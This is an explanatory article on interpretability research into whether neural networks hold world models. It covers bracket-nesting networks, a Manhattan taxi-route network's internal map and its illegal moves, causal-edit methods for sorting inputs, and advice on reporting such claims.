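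All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but on the new ones some counted brackets and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Of the 30 single-layer networks trained without a penalty on large weights, 18 judged the new strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. That rule alone would misclassify about half of the negative examples in training, so these networks must have used something else on familiar strings. A heuristic can have no visible effect on ordinary data and still determine a network's answers on new inputs.

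Using only familiar strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that either pick out or consistently avoid the places where a closing bracket comes too early. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to favour the nesting rule. Of all the networks that favoured the rule, 68% had such a head. Given a random pair of networks, one that followed the nesting rule and one that didn't, this evidence ranked them correctly 85% of the time.

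The training settings predicted even better, with 95% accuracy, because depth and the penalty on large weights strongly affected which rule a network learned. But on combinations of settings that the predictor had not seen, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance, while predictions from the attention heads were still 73% accurate. In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions. An attention pattern on familiar sentences predicted which grammatical rule each model would use on new ones, with 76% of pairs ranked correctly. In both experiments the researchers knew the competing rules in advance, as they rarely do with a large language model.

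Attention heads whose presence predicted which rule a network followed didn't always help it follow that rule. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of bracket-tracking head followed the nesting rule less, but networks with another type followed it more. In the question-forming models, similar ablations of the predictive heads had almost no effect. An internal pattern can therefore reliably indicate what a network has learned without helping to produce its answers.

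The bracket experiment also shows that ablations run only on familiar data can mislead. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed many networks' answers to the new strings. The two effects correlated at only 0.24. The researchers suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a component whose removal does no harm in an ordinary ablation test may still determine how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

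## A worked case: the Manhattan taxi network

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi networks were far from recovering the street map of Manhattan. Even the best network, which was trained on random walks, produced routes that implied a map with impossibly oriented streets and flyovers above other streets.

In September 2026 Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of that random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, and found an almost complete map. They then had to explain why the network's routes implied a bad map.

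### Reading the taxi's position

The researchers averaged the activations over many training rides through each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave a difference-of-means direction for each of about 4,500 intersections. To read the position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a linear probe. Its accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of intersections.

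The network computes the taxi's position partly from its own earlier estimates. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the position information from all earlier moves reduced the accuracy of the current position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the most recent earlier position raised accuracy to 60.0%, and keeping the last six raised it to 91.7%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, and removing the record of the taxi's turns reduced accuracy only to 99.0%.

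### Teleporting the taxi

To test whether the network uses this position code, the researchers edited it. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. For example, the destination might be north of $X$ and east of $T$. After a ride had ended at $X$, they changed the residual stream $h$ at the latest move to

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X,$$

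where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the directions for the two intersections. The edit succeeded if the network's top choice became the move from $T$ to the destination.

The edit succeeded in 93.0% of the 200 scenes used to choose its strength. The success rate was 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. In a larger test on 24,877 scenes, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections tested, and in every scene for 65.8%.

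As in Othello, editing worked best at an earlier layer (11) than reading did (18). The choice of direction also mattered. Edits along the linear probe's directions succeeded at most 59.0% of the time, although the probe read the position almost as well as the averages did.

Each of these edits tests only the next move. The Othello edits were more demanding because they had to produce a whole set of legal moves. The case for a shared position variable therefore also depends on how else the network uses that variable.

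### Streets and legal moves

The network has a map only if it also represents how the intersections connect. To test this, the researchers first applied the network's output step directly to each intersection's average activations at layer 31, a method called the *logit lens*. This gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

They then tested whether the network represents where each street leads. In the *street-steering test*, they inserted an intersection's direction into a nearly blank ride, supplied one move, and ranked intersections by how much their signals grew. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

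A second test used a separate linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the next intersection from the current activations. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections that were not in their training data. The steering result is stronger evidence in one respect, because the network itself computes the step from one intersection to the next, whereas a probe might compute part of that step.

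Failing the steering test is weaker evidence than passing it. In a smaller network, the share of streets with the correct intersection in the top five fell from 59.3% to 32.2% during later training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. The researchers suspect that the artificial ride, which supplies only one earlier position, doesn't suit some networks.

The position code therefore has at least two uses, supporting legal moves and helping to compute the next position. Making a single edit to the code and checking whether the legal moves, the next position and the network's recognition of its destination all change would measure its fan-out more directly.

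### The goal compass

Legal moves alone won't get a taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues also found a *goal compass*, a representation of the direction from the current intersection to the goal. They sorted activations into 16 groups by that direction, averaged each group, and built two axes from weighted sums of the averages:

$$v_1 = \mu_1\cos\theta_1 + \dots + \mu_{16}\cos\theta_{16}, \qquad v_2 = \mu_1\sin\theta_1 + \dots + \mu_{16}\sin\theta_{16}.$$

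Here $\mu_1$ is the average for the first group, $\theta_1$ is that group's central bearing, and so on. The angle of the activations in the plane of these axes gave the goal's bearing with a median error of 18.1°. Setting the angle by hand made the taxi travel in the chosen direction, with the same median error.

Removing the compass barely affected the legality of moves but severely reduced arrivals:

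| Shortest distance to goal | Arrivals, compass intact | Arrivals, compass removed | Legal moves, compass removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% | 99.7% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% | 99.6% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% | 99.5% |

Removing a random plane changed little. A test that scored only legal moves would not have detected the compass. If the test had scored only arrivals, losing the compass might have looked like losing the map.

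Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Pushing against it shortened the average successful route from 3.7 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length, although slightly fewer rides ended at the goal. The network therefore takes roundabout routes partly because it imitates its random-walk training data, so these routes are poor evidence that it can't find a direct one.

### How overlapping directions cause illegal moves

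The network stores its intersections in superposition. 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the intersections' directions, and the angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other one is only 48° on average. A signal for one intersection therefore also partly activates others.

Let $s$ be the strength of the signal along the true intersection's direction, and let $c$ be the cosine similarity between that direction and a wrong intersection's. The wrong intersection then gets a signal of $sc + e$, where $e$ comes from everything else in the stream, which the researchers treat as noise. It overtakes the true one when

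$$e > s(1-c).$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.65. With a signal of 500, the noise has to exceed 175, but if the signal weakens to 240, the noise only has to exceed 84. The network then favours moves that are legal at the wrong intersection, and some of them may be illegal at the taxi's actual intersection.

By the same formula, the network most easily confuses intersections with similar directions. With a signal of 240 and a similarity of 0.1, the noise would have to exceed 216 to cause a mistake. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. In 61% of cases, the intersection with the most similar direction has exactly the same legal moves. The most likely mistakes are therefore often harmless. For example, confusing two crossroads doesn't matter if the driver can go straight on at both. The earlier positions can then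 correct the mistake, and the network recovered from 67.8% of its mistakes within five moves.

The signal is weaker when the goal is far away, when many other intersections have similar directions, and when the route so far is unlikely. It drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions, because those rides typically start nine moves from their goal. The 2024 map came from pairs of start and goal that were typically 32 moves apart. In new rides between such pairs, positions that met both conditions made up 5.4% of the total but produced 57.4% of the illegal moves.

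The researchers also produced the errors deliberately. Weakening the signal and adding noise led to illegal moves on rides where the position had been correct. In another experiment, they strengthened the signal for a wrong intersection that was already partly active. The model's top choice became illegal in 18% to 48% of cases, depending on how much they strengthened it, and every one of those moves was legal at the wrong intersection. Using random directions instead caused illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

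This explanation fits the result better than random slips do. Vafa and colleagues tested whether occasional errors by a network with a good map could explain their result. They changed a random turn in 20% of correct routes, to match the network's share of invalid routes, and the map they rebuilt from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's was. But a driver who confuses two intersections makes turns that are legal at the other one, rather than random turns. A fairer control would rebuild the map from the routes of a simulated driver who has a perfect map but sometimes confuses similar intersections.

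### Four kinds of failure

In the new rides between distant pairs, the network made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. The researchers sorted 1,681 such moves into types and tested a repair that cleared the noise from the position code while keeping the true intersection's signal:

| Failure | Share | What happens | Illegal-move probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with a somewhat similar direction has the strongest signal | 80% |
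| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones still promote illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The true signal is very weak, and the strongest wrong intersection is almost unrelated | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Far from the goal late in the ride, a signal to stop appears and the position code is noisy | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one anyway.

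Overlapping directions best explain the fatal and silent slips, which make up about half of the total. In full corruption, the strongest wrong intersection typically has a similarity of only 0.08 to the true one and shares none of its legal moves. Strengthening the true signal in these cases removes 75% of the illegal-move probability, more than clearing the noise does. Superposition is therefore an important part of the explanation, but the weak signal is a separate problem.

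### Repairing the position

If the map is good and the network sometimes loses its place on it, supplying the right place should help. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction at layer 11 and repeated the behavioural tests:

| Test | Original network | With position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between distant pairs with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
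| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 52.4% | 69.1% |

The repair prevented about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. It also required the experimenters to track the taxi on the real map and supply its correct position. The experiment shows that later layers can make good use of a correct position, but the network can't always find that position itself.

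Single detours, each to the network's lowest-ranked legal move, did no special harm to the position code. Together, they pushed the taxi away from its goal along improbable routes, where the position signal is weak. In a run of 10,000 rides, the network made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped at the wrong place without making an illegal move on another 10.7%.

Someone who wanted to use the network for navigation could reasonably care more about these failures than about its internal map. Even with its position reinforced, the network failed on 28% of the detour rides. Vafa and colleagues were right that it is fragile, and it hasn't recovered the map by their definition, which requires it to accept all legal routes and no others. But the 2026 evidence overturns the further inference that its internal map must be incoherent. The evidence also suggests that training on long rides with distant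 goals may help more than teaching the network more about the streets.

### What the compression score measured

The network can get a low compression score even when it encodes the correct intersection for both routes in a pair. The compression test is meant to check whether the network treats two routes to the same intersection as leading to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs. When they read the position code, both routes gave the correct intersection in every pair, but 94 of the pairs failed the compression test.

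The trouble came later, in the continuations. To show this, the researchers kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Distant destinations need longer continuations and take the taxi into the conditions where the position signal fails:

| Distance to goal | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 moves | 0.06 | 98% |
| 21–30 moves | 0.27 | 82% |
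| 46–60 moves | 4.45 | 40% |
| 61–99 moves | 9.18 | 17% |

The position reading at the end of both routes was still correct in 419 of 420 combinations of route pair and goal. Across the seven distance bands, the correlation between the compression score and the rate of illegal moves was −0.957. The score and the rate both change with distance, so the correlation alone can't show that one causes the other, but the reinforcement experiment supports a causal link for part of the effect.

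Results from two smaller networks support the same conclusion. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained both networks on the same random walks. They tested them on pairs of start and goal whose shortest route was at most 50 moves, so that failures of long-range planning wouldn't be mistaken for a bad map. The network with ordinary training had a compression score of 65%. Beckmann and colleagues tested the same network on the original benchmark, which allows more distant goals, and got 52%.

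A high compression score can also mislead. Early in training, a similar network scored 40% even though only 1.8% of its rides were free of illegal moves. A network can produce the same wrong continuations after two different routes, so the score means little unless the network already does the task reasonably well.

### Comparing the training sets

The favourable conclusion applies only to networks trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on both smaller networks and on the two networks trained on shortest routes. One of the smaller networks was trained with NextLat, a method in which the network also learns to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next move.

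| Training | Intersections read reliably | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection, by probe | Exact legal moves | Compass steering error | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
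| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small network with NextLat | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

The shortest-path networks have a working sense of direction but a weak map, so the 2024 verdict looks broadly right for them. Reading position from averages makes the map look somewhat weaker than it is. In a separate check on the network trained on exact shortest paths, a linear probe found the right intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. But edits along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5% of scenes. Much of the position information the probe found may therefore have little effect on which moves the network chooses.

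Neither network size nor the amount of training explains the difference. The network trained on noisy shortest paths is as large as the large random-walk network and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. But it saw only about a third as many routes, so the variety of the data and the kind of route both remain possible causes.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast on 4×4 grids whose places had new random names in every sequence. They erased the activations for all earlier direction words at a chosen layer and asked the network to complete a loop. A network trained on random walks succeeded every time if the erasure came at layer 8 or later, so by then it had stored what it needed elsewhere. Networks trained to produce shortest paths still depended on the direction words through all 12 layers.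 The data alone may not explain the contrast, because the random-walk network was trained to predict the next step of a walk, while the others were trained to plan a route. The random-walk network's last layers also grouped places by their available moves, much like affordance packing.

The small taxi networks handle detours better than the large one, even though their maps are no better overall. They misidentify the current intersection less often. On rides between distant pairs of intersections, the large network's strongest signal was for the wrong intersection at 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the small network and 0.24% for the small network with NextLat. The small networks also trained for six passes through the data instead of one, so the large network might improve with more training.

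### What the network learned first

Beckmann and colleagues retrained the small random-walk network and tested it at 12 points during training. It learned which moves are legal and which way the goal lies well before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart:

| Training updates | Exact legal moves | Error in reading the compass | Intersections read reliably | Rides with no illegal move |
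|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% |

The legal-move figures come from each intersection's average activations, which smooth out errors on single rides. The network could therefore score 86.8% on legal moves at a stage when almost every ride contained an illegal move.

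Affordance packing also appeared early. After 10,000 updates, 98.3% of intersections had a direction closest to the average direction of intersections with the same legal moves. This later fell to 89.0% as individual intersections became more distinct. The grouping therefore probably began because it helped to predict the next move, and later became useful as protection against confused positions. These results come from a single training run, and the researchers chose which layers to examine using the finished network, so they could have missed an earlier position code in a different layer.

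## Judging networks that mix a state variable with local rules

The taxi network has an accurate map but sometimes loses its position on it. Othello-GPT has a shared representation of the board but applies local rules to it. A good verdict on such a network specifies the inputs on which it uses the state variable and how much of its behaviour the variable explains. A plain yes or no about whether it has a world model would misdescribe part of the evidence.

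### Local and approximate world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *local* if it has explanatory power for only some states of the world. The causal condition then has to hold only on a subset $W'$ of the world $W$:

$$k(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)) \quad \text{for } z = f_1(\alpha(w)),\ w \in W'.$$

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues, in which a language model read descriptions of actions in one narrow domain. The model's activations contained variables that reflected the resulting situation, but there was no evidence that these variables explained anything about how it handled other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models may be the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

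A world model is *approximate* if it explains only part of what the network does on the same inputs. On the ring, the colour answer might depend on both the cell code and a set of rules applied directly to the steps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks may combine a world model with rules like these, and that Othello-GPT probably does.

Accuracy after an edit is a poor measure of such a mixture. Suppose the new colour's logit is 10 below the old colour's before the edit, and a real change of trip would put it 10 above. If the cell code supplies 60% of the evidence, the edit puts the new colour's logit 2 above the old colour's, and the answer changes every time. If it supplies 40%, the new colour's logit is still 2 below after the edit, and the answer never changes. The success rates are 100% and 0%, even though both networks are mixtures. The graded scores from the fan-out test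 would be 0.6 and 0.4, which describe the networks much better.

### One average, two regimes

Suppose an experimenter copies a new cell code into 1,000 trips and counts an edit as a success if the colour, landmark and distance answers all fit the new cell. The edit succeeds on 98% of the 800 trips that stop short of a full circuit of the ring, and on 35% of the 200 that go further. The overall rate is

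$$\frac{0.98 \times 800 + 0.35 \times 200}{1000} = \frac{784 + 70}{1000} = 85.4\%.$$

A network whose edits failed at random on 14.6% of all trips would get the same score, even though its fault could appear on any trip and the first network has a dependable cell code with a known limit.

Repeating the edit can distinguish random failure from two regimes. If the experimenter copies 20 different codes into each trip, random failure predicts about 17 successes on a typical trip. Two regimes predict 19 or 20 successes on most trips and an average of seven on the long ones. If the edit always succeeds on 70 of the long trips and never on 130, trip length does not correctly separate the two regimes. If it succeeds about seven times on nearly every long trip, the cell code probably competes with something else on all of them.

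The experimenter should choose the dividing line on one set of trips and measure the success rates on another, because any account looks reliable if the line is drawn to exclude its failures. The choice of source trips also affects the overall success rate. The figures above assume that every copied code came from a short trip. Suppose the sources included long trips, and edits succeeded 98% of the time when both trips were short and 35% of the time otherwise. The overall rate would then be 0.64 × 98% + 0.36 × 35% = 75.3%, even though the network is the same.

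### Sorting inputs by how they respond to edits

Often there is no obvious feature, such as trip length, to sort inputs by. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort them by the results of the edits instead. They keep only the inputs the network answers correctly, and find a place in the network where edits to the proposed variable work at least sometimes. They then swap the variable between every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if the swap produces the predicted answer in both directions. A *bucket* is a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

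*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) drew the same kind of graph but looked for groups in which every pair was linked, so a single failed swap could break up a group. The 98% rule tolerates some failed swaps, but a large bucket is still unlikely to form by chance. If every swap had an independent 85.4% chance of success, about 73% of pairs would be linked, and the largest bucket among 1,000 inputs would have fewer than about 40 members.

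Li, Tan and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to evaluate $(a \wedge b) \vee c$. Each letter stands for a comparison between two symbols in the input. They proposed that one location stored the final answer, and swaps there worked 78% of the time. The inputs fell into two buckets, one where $a \wedge b$ was false and one where it was true. This suggests the location stores only $c$.

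A calculation supports that reading. If the location stores only $c$, a swap gives the right result whenever $c$ is true in the source, which is half the time. Otherwise it works only if $a \wedge b$ has the same value in both inputs, which has probability $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$. The expected success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 81%, close to the measured 78%. The researchers recovered the rest of the expression by repeating the procedure on $a \wedge b$. An intermediate score can thus mean that the network stores a simpler variable than the one proposed.

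The second experiment used lists of statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", with ten people, containers and drinks, followed by a question about who filled a certain container. The proposed variable was the queried item's position in the list. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 24% of pairs were linked, but the main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three items and the last one. Swaps among new inputs worked 90% of the time when a classifier selected the inputs by item position alone, and 98% when a classifier used the model's internal features. The position variable therefore seems to apply only near the two ends of the list.

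The third experiment is less convincing. The researchers looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city, but their best edit worked only 14.3% of the time. The method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, with success rates of about 98%. But swapping "English" between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would produce the same buckets. Li, Tan and colleagues rightly conclude that the edit doesn't capture language in general, but the high scores are not good evidence that it captures English or Spanish either. The logic experiment has the same weakness in one bucket, because the answer is always "true" when $a \wedge b$ is true. Experimenters using this method should score only swaps between inputs with different predicted answers.

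Keeping only correctly answered inputs prevents the network's own mistakes from counting against the proposed variable. But it would also have removed the taxi network's illegal moves, the behaviour that needed explaining. Wrong answers therefore need a separate analysis.

### Combining several accounts of one network

Sorting shows where an account fails, but not what the network does there instead. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) assign different inputs to different causal models. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had the full sum. In between, no informative account fitted every input. The best partial-sum account, that the network had already added the first two numbers, was true for only some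 inputs.

One of the available accounts is trivial. It says only that the network gets from the input to the answer, so it is always correct but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues define the *strength* of a combined model as the share of inputs that get a more informative account:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial account}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

The method sets a minimum success rate for swaps, then gives each account as many inputs as it can handle at that rate. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single accounts covered at most half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every account covered all the inputs, so someone who treated 80% as a pass would have accepted each one as complete.

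Adding accounts tends to increase coverage even if some of them are wrong, because the same swaps are used both to assign inputs to each account and to measure how well it does on them. The remedy is to find a rule that assigns inputs to accounts and test it on new inputs, as Li, Tan and colleagues do with their classifiers. A short rule, such as "use the cell code unless the trip goes all the way round the ring", is much better evidence of separate mechanisms than a long list of exceptions.

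A more direct approach is to design edits for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this for lists like the one about drinks. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last token from a run on another list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The possible answers identify what the edit carried over:

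| Answer after the edit | What the copied activations supplied |
|---|---|
| Jam | The position of the item, second in the list |
| Ale | The name in the question, Ann |
| Pie | A pointer to the answer itself |
| Tea | Nothing that affects the answer |

With 20 items in the list, position almost alone determined the answer at the two ends but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the model relied more on the name and the pointer. The pattern held in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also built a causal model that adds up the three influences, with a position signal that is sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle. Its predicted probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the language model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version using only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every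 item the same probability.

This result also shows that a mixture need not include a heuristic. Looking up the name and following the pointer each give the right answer on their own. The model is hard to describe because it uses several sound methods to different degrees.

The same design works on the ring. After seven clockwise steps, the agent is in cell 7, which is blue, but Network H's rule for short trips that end with four clockwise steps favours green. The experimenter then copies in the code for cell 9, which is yellow. An answer of yellow would show that the cell code decides the answer, green would point to the rule, and blue would suggest that the network still gets the real cell from another source.

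### Result patterns and the next test

Most conflicting results leave more than one explanation, and each pattern in the table calls for a different follow-up test.

| Pattern of results | Reading it supports | Main alternative | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the variable, but edits have no effect | Readable but not used | The edit used the wrong direction or layer | Choose the direction by its effect on one query, then try it on others at several layers |
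| Edits change the answer, but probes fail | Used in a form the probe can't read | The edit copies some other signal | Probe for other descriptions of the state, and swap between inputs that differ only in the variable |
| An edit changes one query only | Used by one query only | The edit hit a late copy of a shared variable | Repeat the edit at earlier layers |
| Edits work on some inputs only | Local world model | The successful swaps required no change | Score only swaps that should change the answer, on new inputs |
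| Edits shift every answer partway | State variable plus direct rules | The edit is too weak, or later layers undo it | Remove the suspected rules and see whether the edit has its full effect |
| Edits work, but the network makes many mistakes | Shared but unreliably recruited | The later lookups are faulty | Supply the correct value and count the remaining mistakes |
| Removing early components harms all state queries gradually | Many rules feeding one variable | General machinery that every task needs | Restore the variable after the removal and see whether all the answers recover |
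| Removing late components harms one answer at a time | Local rules reading a shared variable | Separate rules that read the input | Edit the variable and see whether the rules respond to the new state |

Othello provides an example of the first pattern. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer network encodes the board linearly, but that only deeper networks use this board for their predictions. The same probe result can therefore mean different things in two networks trained on the same game. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two models that handle both text and images. Probes worked in both. In Chameleon-7B, an edit along one direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points on spatial answers. In BAGEL, an edit of this kind had no clear effect,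 and editing 16 directions at once had an effect that wasn't selective for spatial answers. The 16-direction result makes it less likely that the first edit failed because it changed too few directions, but it doesn't rule out a poor choice of layer.

In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that copying some middle-layer activations from another image changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the activations for the objects, but copying those activations changed nothing. Someone who probed and edited only one of these layers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole network.

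The last row of the table applies to Othello-GPT's rule-like neurons. Singh and colleagues predicted the neurons' activity about as well from the network's own board representation as from the real board. This is only weak evidence that the rules read a shared board representation, because the two boards nearly always agree. A stronger test would flip one disc in the representation without changing the list of moves, then check whether the neurons whose patterns include that disc switch on or off as their rules predict.

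### What to report

A claim about a world model should include enough detail for someone else to find a counterexample:

- the variable and the description of the state that it encodes, such as the cell as one of 12 labels
- the layer, token position and directions that store it, and how the experimenter chose them
- the range of inputs, including the inputs that supplied the edited values
- every query tested, including those that failed and those that should not have changed
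- the controls, such as random edits of the same size, an untrained network and a probe on the raw input
- the result that would have counted against the claim, which the experimenter should write down before running the test.

For the invented ring network, a good report might read: "Twelve directions after layer 4 encode the current cell at the last step. We found them with the colour query and tested them on new trips. On trips shorter than a full circuit, copying the code from another short trip made the colour, landmark and distance answers all fit the new cell in 98% of cases, compared with 1% for random edits of the same size. The reported number of steps did not change. On longer trips the success rate was 35%, and we do not know what else the network uses there. We decided in advance to reject the hypothesis of a shared cell code if fewer than 80% of edits on short trips changed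 all three answers correctly, or if we found directions at this layer that changed one answer without changing the others."
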